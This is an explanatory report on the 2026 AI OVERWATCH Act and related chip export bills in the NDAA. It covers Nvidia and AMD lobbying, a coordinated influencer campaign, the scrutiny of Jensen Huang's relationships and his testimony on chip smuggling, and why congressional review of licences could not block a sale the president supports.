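Trump has vetoed an NDAA before, in December 2020, mainly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits and because it required renaming bases that honoured Confederates. Congress overrode him, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A second override would be embarrassing, particularly over chips for China.

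An override would be less certain this time. The House passed its 2026 bill by 219 to 206, and an override would need 284 votes if the same number of members voted. The negotiated version usually attracts more support than the one the House first passes, and some Democrats who disliked the bill might vote to override a veto over the chip provisions. Time would also be short, and if the veto held, the new Congress would have to start again in January.

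Quietly asking the negotiators to drop the chip provisions would be much easier politically for Trump than a veto, and that approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act. He could also sign the bill and issue a statement disputing the provisions, as presidents often do with parts of the NDAA that they think limit their powers. The provisions would still become law, but the statement would warn Congress that he might read them narrowly.

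Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. His estimate covers the whole group of bills, so the odds for the AI OVERWATCH Act alone could be lower. He expected a deal in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board had already reinstated Huang on 23 November, after the president vouched for him.

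## Chipmakers and the lobbying over the bill

The H200 rule names chips made by Nvidia and AMD, and both companies began lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act within weeks of its introduction. Chipmakers had defeated a milder measure in December 2025 with help from the White House, and in September 2026 the two companies reportedly asked for that help again. Some of their largest customers wanted tighter controls.

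### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have required Nvidia and AMD to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under an American arms embargo. The Senate easily passed Banks' measure on 9 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the industry.

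Nvidia argued that the act would restrict competition worldwide and was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, also opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act, which would have given them priority over their Chinese rivals in buying chips.

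The House had left the GAIN AI Act out of its own defence bill, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) noted. On 6 November Senator Jim Banks also introduced it as a separate bill. His *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025) lists five cosponsors, including Warren, Cotton and Schumer. Two weeks later the White House Office of Legislative Affairs joined David Sacks's effort to kill the measure. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put its chances at "slim to none".

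Jensen Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington on 3 December. The same week, lawmakers left the act out of the final defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* linked the outcome to Huang's visit, but the measure was already close to failing by then. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* credited Nvidia's longer campaign, in which the White House had sided with the company. It is hard to say how much Nvidia affected the result, because Sacks wanted to sell more chips abroad anyway. Trump allowed H200 sales five days after Huang's visit.

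### The January campaign on social media

H.R. 6875 had attracted little public attention before 15 January 2026, the day the H200 rule took effect and six days before the markup. That day, about a dozen conservative accounts on X attacked the bill in very similar words. They included those of the activist Laura Loomer, the former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale and the commentator Ryan Fournier, as well as Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an article in Model Republic, a newsletter from the watchdog group the Midas Project, first reported the pattern. The accounts it quoted had about 9.2 million followers in total, though many people presumably follow several of them.

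The posts probably had a common source. Seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two posts, one of which also used that phrase, spelled "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a mistake that is hard to make without copying and pasting.

Much of what they said was wrong. One post called the bill's sponsors "degenerate Democrats", though all of them were Republicans. Loomer wrote that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could "greenlight" sales to China if his party won the House. But the bill gave Congress no power to approve a sale that the administration opposed, and Jeffries could not have blocked a sale with House votes alone. The claim that the bill would limit Trump's discretion was more accurate.

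Nobody has publicly shown who organised the posts, or whether anyone paid for them. Model Republic suspected Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post without disclosing it. Several of the accounts had promoted causes or films linked to the firm, and Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's had acknowledged paid partnerships for one of the films. This history is weak evidence about who was behind these posts, and Model Republic accepted that allies might simply have shared talking points. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts.

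The following month, the same newsletter carried a more confident assessment by Johnston, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*. He wrote that the evidence pointed to a paid operation, "likely" run through Influenceable. He had found a similar burst of posts against a Florida bill on data centres, and both bursts lasted 27 hours.

Mast blamed Nvidia, writing on X of Huang's "paid minions" and accusing the influencers of copying the company's talking points. At the markup, Warren Davidson said influencers were acting "at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists", according to Axios. Nvidia had an obvious motive, and Huang had already opposed the bill in public. But the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) reported that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign, and Nvidia did not answer its request for comment. Techdirt's *Right Wing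 Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* said it was unclear which technology company, or even which country, was responsible.

Supporters of the bill lobbied more conventionally. Before the vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet arguing that the bill would speed up exports to allies and so help Trump's AI plan.

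### What the lobbying disclosures show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which issues they raised and which parts of the government they contacted. They do not have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill.

Nvidia reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying from January to March 2026. Its report lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, a bill on remote access to chips and the coming defence bill. The company's contacts on these trade issues included both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three White House offices, one of them the National Security Council. One of its lobbyists, Zachary Isakowitz, had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, Mast's predecessor as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

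AMD spent $990,000 in the same quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a site that tracks these filings. AMD's *Lobbying Report* (2026) also lists H.R. 6875. It lists Congress and ten other agencies and offices, including BIS and the FBI.

Neither company spent more in early 2026 than it had while fighting the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia had reported $1.46 million for the last quarter of 2025 and AMD $1.67 million. Nvidia's spending then fell to $1.25 million in April to June 2026, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. Spending may have risen after the bill entered the Senate's defence package in July. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 22 percent more in July to September than in the previous quarter. That combined figure does not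 show Nvidia's share of the increase, and all three companies also lobby on other subjects.

Nvidia had already expanded its lobbying in 2025, when its budget rose sevenfold to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. One of the outside firms it hired, BGR Government Affairs (2026), reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last three months of 2025. Two of the five lobbyists on the account had been senior aides to Roger Wicker, whose manager's amendment included the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and was due to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026. BGR's report lists only chip trade and AI in general, so it doesn't show that they lobbied Wicker about either bill. Legis1 reported that another registration added ten lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader.

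On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) described an effort costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. It reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Pritchard (2026) found in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* that Nvidia's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025, and that the filings did not account for $3.7 million of CBS's total.

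Banks told Huang in December that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia reported spending about that much on all its lobbying in 2025, on subjects from export controls to energy, so it must have spent less on his bill.

All these sums are tiny for Nvidia, which took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Three months of lobbying cost it less than two minutes' revenue. Access to officials probably mattered more than money. Huang could meet the president, and sources told CBS News that Teter spoke to government officials, including Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Nvidia has since also sought to influence elections by forming a political action committee, a fund that can give employees' donations to candidates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reports that the company told staff that decisions in Congress could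 have substantial consequences for the AI industry.

### The September effort to change the defence bill

In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat their lobbying success of the year before. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a Politico report of 29 September that both companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Their targets included the AI OVERWATCH Act and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act.

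The two companies were well placed to lobby. Huang and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping a week earlier. On the day of the Politico report, Huang was due at the White House for a meeting on AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who would have great influence over the final defence bill.

Before the dinner, in a letter of 22 September, Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table with Xi. She called for a halt to Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, and said Trump seemed willing to do business with the company "regardless of what it does to our country". Her office complained that Huang had refused to testify publicly under oath. In June, Nvidia had sent a letter declining an invitation to the Banking Committee's hearing on AI, without giving a reason.

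Nobody has publicly identified any changes that the companies won. The shorter ban and milder certifications date from July, before the reported push. By early December, the three bills were still in the package, and Huang was telling senators that he supported controls.

### The companies' case and Nvidia's sales in China

Huang's main public objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act was about who should run export controls. "Export control has been assigned to Commerce for good reason," he said in early January, adding that one enforcement authority was "plenty". Chipmakers also argue that tighter limits would cost them revenue they need for research and hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

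The complaint about procedure has some merit. A chipmaker has to plan production months ahead, and a buyer might choose Huawei to avoid the uncertainty of the bill's separate licences and 30-day wait. But BIS would do most of the new paperwork, and Nvidia already has to supply much of the underlying information under the H200 rule.

The revenue argument depends on what China might buy in future. MarketBeat's *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war* cited a projection that Nvidia would earn $50 billion from AI chips there, but actual sales have been far lower. Faisal reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had made $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips and had stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

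Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 2026 put these numbers in proportion:

- China sales of $2.4 billion would be about 2.5 percent of that quarter's revenue of $96.2 billion.
- If the projected $50 billion is an annual figure, it would be about 13 percent of revenue at the July rate.
- Quarterly revenue had risen by $49.5 billion in a year. Growth, nearly all of it outside China, was therefore adding about as much every quarter as the projection expected China to bring in altogether.
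- Nvidia returned $26 billion to shareholders in the quarter, more than ten times its latest quarterly sales in China.

A company in this position does not need Chinese customers to pay for its research. AMD is much smaller, so losing those customers might hurt it more.

Even the $2.4 billion overstates what the bill would put at risk. Nvidia cannot currently sell Blackwells to China, so banning them would only remove a possible future market. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres, if it is still in the bill, may also cover part of the existing trade. Mills reports, for example, that China's industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba about their plans to buy an Nvidia workstation chip, the RTX Pro 5500.

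The Huawei argument is more serious. The research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50 percent. Years of American controls helped create an opening for Huawei. But the steepest part of Nvidia's decline came in a year when Washington was relaxing the rules on H200s and Congress had not passed the bill. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips must explain much of the decline, and Nvidia cannot remove that pressure by lobbying in Washington.

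### Cloud companies and AI developers

Nvidia's biggest customers had interests that differed from the chipmaker's. Microsoft endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, according to Model Republic. Like the GAIN AI Act, the bill was meant to protect American buyers' place in the queue for chips. It also included the licence exemption for trusted American companies with data centres abroad, though Microsoft would gain less if negotiators have dropped that exemption. Cloud companies could lose business if the December terms on remote access made it harder to rent computing power to Chinese customers.

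Among AI developers, Anthropic lobbied most heavily on chip export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued for strict controls, and Loomer named him in January as one of the bill's supporters. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that the company had already lobbied on BIS's export controls and the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, more than either Nvidia or OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that export controls were among its main issues and that its lobbyists met White House and Commerce officials and members of both chambers.

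Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting chip exports as well as its stated security concerns, since Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors. Its spending supported regulation of those exports, which complicates a common view of AI lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

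### Equipment makers and Beijing

ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell chipmaking machines, not AI chips, so their concern was the MATCH Act, the bill in the same package that covered those machines. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal, a far larger share than Nvidia currently gets from its Chinese sales. The servicing rules matter most to ASML because lithography machines need regular maintenance for years after the sale.

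Negotiators softened those rules. Under the December terms Faisal describes, a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work outright. But allied governments would have only 150 days to adopt matching controls, down from 240 in the June draft.

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, named the MATCH Act in its lobbying report for early 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative. The report doesn't include the company's position on the bill. Applied Materials could benefit if foreign rivals had to follow the same restrictions as American firms, but it could also lose sales in China.

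The Chinese government opposed the whole package. In the July statement that objected to "negative content about China", the embassy spokesman Liu Chang also warned that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains would serve nobody's interest. He urged Washington to respect the market and free trade rules, Chow reported. The appeal to the market was not very convincing, because Beijing was directing its own companies away from American chips. Its worry about supply chains is easier to understand for the MATCH Act, because Chinese factories can make AI chips to replace Nvidia's only if they can get chipmaking machines and keep them running.

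## The Nvidia inquiries and the December agreement on the defence bill

At the end of October 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was one of three chip bills in a package of amendments that the Senate had not adopted, and Nvidia had been lobbying to get it removed or weakened. News reports in the following weeks revealed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The reports helped the bill, though their effect is easy to exaggerate. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, whose consent the sponsors still needed, accepted all three bills for the final NDAA. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final NDAA nor voted on it.

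### The November reports about Jensen Huang

The woman, Alice Huang, is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. In *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Mollman and Feldman attribute the suspicion about her to US intelligence officials. Jensen Huang later told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had not given her sensitive company information, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

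Megaspeed matters more for export policy than the relationship does. Nvidia and the Justice Department are both investigating whether Megaspeed or companies linked to it smuggled chips into China. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. On 3 December a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman. Smuggling could still have taken place, because a customer can divert chips that Nvidia sold legally.

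Supporters of the chip bills immediately cited the news to press for their passage. In a joint statement on 9 November, Banks and Warren said Huang's confirmation of the relationship made their security concerns "even more urgent" and called on Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act in the NDAA. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House with Bill Huizenga, said it was time to get that bill "across the finish line". Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress had become more likely to act (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, The Straits Times, 2026).

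These reactions are weak evidence of a shift, because everyone quoted already supported the bills. Banks and Warren had asked the Commerce Department in March to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China, eight months before the affair became public.

Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave a more specific reason to expect a change. He said the White House was the remaining obstacle, and that it would now be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia in a fight with Congress". He too supported the bills, but his reasoning is consistent with what happened to the GAIN AI Act, which the White House and Nvidia had opposed together. By November 2026 an alliance with Nvidia's chief executive was harder to defend in public.

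The scandal also made it harder for opponents to argue their case. A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told Reuters that the company was considered the biggest opponent of both the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, had argued that the measures could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Nvidia and the council both declined to comment when Reuters asked about the affair.

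### The resignation and the return

Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. He testified in December that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to Nvidia's board and that the board had not asked him directly about the relationships until recently.

Huang's departure might have eased the pressure on Congress to legislate, because Nvidia could have presented the problem as one man's conduct and offered a new chief executive as the remedy. His return ruled out that argument and involved the White House more closely. Huang told the senators that Trump had telephoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let administration officials reassure the board about taking him back.

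Meanwhile, the administration had not changed its public position on exports. Around 20 November, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Giving Congress a review of H200 licences would contradict that remark, but a ban on Blackwells would not, since he was talking about older chips.

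### Eleven hours in the House

On 1 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China interviewed Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Their chairmen were Brian Mast, who wrote the bill, and John Moolenaar, one of its first cosponsors, so Huang was unlikely to win either of them over. But the interview kept Nvidia in the news during the week when negotiators were finishing the NDAA.

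Nvidia had made a concession the day before, announcing that companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nick Patience, a technology analyst who watched the whole Senate hearing two days later, said it tracked more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia was hiring a chief compliance officer who would report to both Huang and the board.

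Chris McGuire assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, so 100,000 would be about 2 percent of that year's production. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software. The announcement still weakened the case against the Chip Security Act, because Nvidia could hardly call location checks impractical while requiring them of its own customers. The act would add a legal duty that covers every exporter and that Nvidia could not later drop.

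### What Huang told the Senate about smuggling

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Scott opened by naming three ways around the controls: smuggling, middlemen in third countries, and remote access to chips abroad. He mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He also demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", according to the transcript Hendrix published.

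Huang then told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," an admission that led most news reports. Patience described this as the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling. Reuters reported that until the Justice Department brought smuggling indictments in 2025, Huang and Nvidia had argued that none was happening.

Huang did not accept that Nvidia was at fault. According to him, the diversion happens further down the supply chain, after computer makers have bought Nvidia's chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it thought would divert them to China. In his prepared statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he had promised to "get to the bottom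 of" the matter.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent computing power to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that this was "precisely one of the challenges, because obviously they're not my customers". He called identifying the final users "a real problem for the world, for us".

That answer is a problem for both the administration's H200 rule and the bill, because both depend on someone vouching for what happens to a chip after the sale. If Nvidia often cannot tell who is using its chips, a certification based on its information is less reliable. The problem is smaller for a licensed H200 sale, because the application has to identify the buyer and some of the intended users.

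The senators were sceptical about how little Huang could recall. He has about 60 direct reports, which is meant to keep him well informed, yet by Patience's account he repeatedly could not remember when he learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's list of companies it would not sell to. Huang also said Nvidia was still looking into Megaspeed's affiliates, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports.

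Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who had cosponsored S. 4456 and led the MATCH Act in the Senate, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say". Ricketts wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear on 17 December.

Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws" and described its new safeguards. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton said the administration had consistently held that the most advanced chips should go to American innovators, not to "Chinese shell companies". He did not say whether Trump would accept the chip bills.

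### Banks and Huang's change of position

Huang defended selling older generations of American technology to China throughout. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why he favoured selling chips there, he argued that this technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". His position is compatible with a ban on Blackwells, which would leave the H200 on sale. It is less compatible with the strict certifications in S. 4456, which might stop most H200 sales in practice.

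Banks questioned whether Huang's support for controls was sincere, reminding him that Nvidia had hired "dozens of lobbyists" to fight the GAIN AI Act and had pressed Banks to abandon it. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he asked. Huang said he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports.

In December 2025 Huang told reporters at the Capitol that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", yet he criticised the earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have made that a legal requirement. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* says he argued that the act would harm the United States and expressed relief at reports that lawmakers had dropped it. He can consistently support a bill's goal while opposing the bill, and he may still hold that position. If so, his support in December 2026 would be of little use to Banks, who wanted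 the statute.

Warren had made a related complaint in the summer, after Huang declined to testify at the committee's June hearing on AI but dined privately with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, she asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the bipartisan chip bills. By December he was under oath and on television, and approaching the same senators privately would have been much riskier for them.

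After the hearing, Banks told CNN that there was a "good chance" Huang had lied, citing "inconsistencies" in his testimony (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*). In an interview with PBS News, he accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security (*Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). These are a sponsor's accusations, and Nvidia maintains that it complied with the law.

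### Scott accepts the three bills

Scott had said little about the chip bills before December. At the June hearing, Warren and other committee members had called for a markup of bipartisan legislation on AI chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). There is no sign that Scott scheduled one, and the bills stayed in the Senate's defence package without his public support.

On 3 December Tim Scott signalled "for the first time" that he supported adding chip measures to the defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Politico called this "a significant endorsement". Bloomberg, as relayed by Faisal, reported more definitely that Scott had signed off on adding the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the NDAA, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.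 House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills.

The date of the leaders' agreement is not public. On 9 November Reuters still described the bills as "slated for possible inclusion", so the leaders probably agreed between then and 3 December. If so, they agreed after the reports about Huang had appeared.

Scott gave his approval shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's testimony, including the admission about smuggling, cannot have persuaded him. However, he had presumably read the prepared statement, and the month of news before the hearing may well have influenced him.

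The agreement softened some provisions, most clearly the MATCH Act's rules on servicing machines in China. The AI OVERWATCH Act's main concessions dated from July, and the December terms kept its 18-month period as a minimum. Warren, the package's leading Democratic supporter, still backed all three bills despite the concessions.

### Whether the affair changed the outcome

The bill had already made considerable progress without the affair. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported on 15 July that the bill was in the Senate's defence package, almost four months before anyone reported Huang's relationship.

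But inclusion in that package did not guarantee enactment, as the GAIN AI Act's failure in 2025 had shown. That precedent gave Nvidia and AMD a good chance when they set out in September 2026 to repeat the outcome.

The affair probably mattered most because it made the chip bills harder to remove quietly. The earlier method relied on the White House quietly asking a few negotiators, whose decision most voters would never notice. In December 2026, removing the bills would have been front-page news, and the president would have appeared to be protecting a company under investigation by both chambers. Some Republicans had also become more willing to risk a quarrel with him. On the day of the hearing, Political Wire reported in a headline that Cotton, the Chip Security Act's Senate sponsor, would pursue the Nvidia inquiry even if it implicated Trump.

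There are other explanations for the timing. Negotiators usually ask other committees to approve provisions in the final weeks, so Scott would have had to decide in late November or December anyway. He may have been willing all along and waited until someone needed an answer, so his silence before December is not evidence of opposition.

The November elections may also have contributed, though no one involved has publicly given them as a reason. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as Patience notes. Gregory Meeks, who wants to ban H200 sales outright, would normally take over the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Warren would be in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee. An 18-month ban on chips that Nvidia already could not sell to China would have been tolerable to a Republican who disliked the prospect of a harsher bill, or to a White House that wanted H200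 sales to continue.

The affair seems to have had less influence on the bill's contents than on its chances. The minimum length of the Blackwell ban was the same in December as in July. One addition, on Chinese companies renting chips in overseas data centres, does match the concerns at the hearing. Scott named that practice in his opening statement, and the scandal had drawn attention to a Singapore company. But he also said committee members had been raising the problem for "several months", so the drafting could have begun earlier.

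It is also odd that the Megaspeed scandal helped the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose main parts deal with sales that the government has licensed or might license. The suspicion about Megaspeed is that chips reached China without a licence, which existing law already prohibits. The location checks in the Chip Security Act are a far more direct response. The AI OVERWATCH Act benefited because it was in the same package, and because the affair made lawmakers less willing to leave licensing to officials on close terms with Nvidia.

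Most likely, the bill would have reached the final negotiations anyway and could easily have been dropped there. The affair made it much harder to drop, though how much this mattered depends on how seriously the White House would otherwise have tried to remove the bill, and the White House had not said what it would do.

### The defence bill on 4 December 2026

Leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the NDAA, but on 4 December the final text was not public, so nobody outside the negotiations could confirm that the act was in it or check the wording. According to Faisal, Bloomberg had reported that negotiators could release the text as soon as that week. Neither chamber had voted on the final bill. Banks was still urging Congress to pass the measure on 5 December.

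The wording matters because the agreement was between leaders, and neither chamber appears to have passed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Once negotiators publish a final NDAA, members generally vote on the whole bill and have little chance to restore anything left out. An omission would therefore be hard to fix before this Congress ends in early January.

A dispute unrelated to chips could also delay the chip bills, or cause them to fail with the rest of the defence package. The NDAA that the House passed in July includes the SAVE America Act, the voting measure behind the conservative revolt in June, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats could block a final text that kept the measure, as they blocked debate on the Senate's own version in July. Dropping it could lose the votes of House conservatives, and the House passed its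 version by only 13 votes. Democrats who opposed that version might make up the difference if the measure were removed.

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a complete failure would be unusual. The timetable is not alarming either, because the Senate still had the final bill before it in mid-December 2025, according to a Marketplace report from that month, and the bill became law. A similar schedule in 2026 would put the votes around Lutnick's hearing on 17 December.

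## Whether congressional review could stop a chip sale

If the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law, congressional review of chip licences is unlikely to stop any sale that the president wants. Congress could block a licence only by passing a law against it, and the president could veto that law. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since 1986 and has never used it to stop one. The review might still change which sales an administration proposes, but the ban on Blackwell-class chips is the stronger part of the bill.

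Many descriptions of the bill suggest that Congress could stop a chip sale on its own. Tom's Hardware wrote that the bill would give Congress "ultimate control" over exports of powerful AI chips to adversaries, and a Washington Examiner article opposed it as a congressional "veto power". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* was more careful, saying that Congress could block an export through a joint resolution of disapproval. That is correct for H.R. 6875 but not for S. 4456, which has no such provision. The announcement also leaves out the president's part in the process.

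### The arms-sale model

In the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race* (2026), Mast said he had modelled the bill on the way Congress oversees foreign military sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must notify Congress before completing a large arms sale. The notice period is 30 days for most countries and 15 for NATO members and a few other allies, and if Congress does nothing, the sale goes ahead. For most countries, the rule applies to major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). The rule covers arms sales between governments and sales by companies under a State Department licence. A chip sale resembles a licensed company sale.

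Much of Congress's influence over arms sales comes before the formal notice. By a custom that began with a Defense Department letter in 1976, the executive first tells the two foreign affairs committees about a major sale in confidence, now usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. A member with serious concerns can place a "hold" on the sale, and the State Department generally waits until it has addressed them, though no law requires it to. The chip bill requires a similar formal notice but not this earlier stage. BIS and the committees could develop a similar custom, but only if BIS wanted to.

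The bill is in some ways stricter than the arms-sale review process it is modelled on. It has no minimum value, so even a licence for a single server would go to Congress. Later versions of the bill allow 60 days for review in summer, whereas the review period for arms sales keeps running when Congress is away.

But weapons often take years to deliver, and Congress can pass a law against a sale at any time before delivery. In 1985 it was still setting conditions for surveillance aircraft that President Reagan had agreed to sell to Saudi Arabia in 1981. A company can ship chips soon after it gets a licence, so Congress would have much less time to act after the 30 days ended.

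### INS v. Chadha

Congress could once veto arms sales. A 1974 law let it block a sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. This was a "legislative veto", a provision that lets Congress, or part of it, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains that some of these provisions let a single committee cancel a decision.

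The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration authorities had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student, to stay in the country after his visa expired. The House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision, which would have led to his deportation. The Court held that the provision allowing the House to do this was unconstitutional, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. An export licence gives a company a legal right to ship its goods, so Congress cannot cancel one by its own vote alone.

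Congress rewrote the arms-sale procedure to comply in February 1986. Mortsolf's *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue* calls the change "unheralded, yet highly significant". Since then, blocking a sale has required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. FDD Action was therefore only partly right that the chip bill would apply the process used for arms sales since 1976. The 30-day notice dates from 1976, but the current way of blocking a sale dates from 1986 and is much weaker than the one it replaced.

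### How many votes Congress would need

A licence reaches Congress only after the president's Commerce Department has decided to approve it, so he would normally veto a resolution to block it. The vote totals below are for a Congress with every seat filled and every member voting.

| Aim | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a licence with the president's agreement | 218 | 51 with fast-track rules; otherwise 60 to end debate | Signs |
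| Block a licence over a veto | 290 | 67 | Overridden |
| Repeal a ban on Blackwells with the president's agreement | 218 | 60 to end debate | Signs |

A president could therefore save a sale with the support of either 34 senators or 146 House members, even if everyone else in Congress opposed it. A party with a bare majority in each chamber would need 72 representatives and 16 senators from the other party to override his veto.

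The committee's 42 to 2 vote for the bill is a poor guide to how members would vote on a particular sale. At the same meeting, Republicans rejected even Amo's non-binding statement against H200 sales, and voting for a resolution to block a licence would be a much bigger step.

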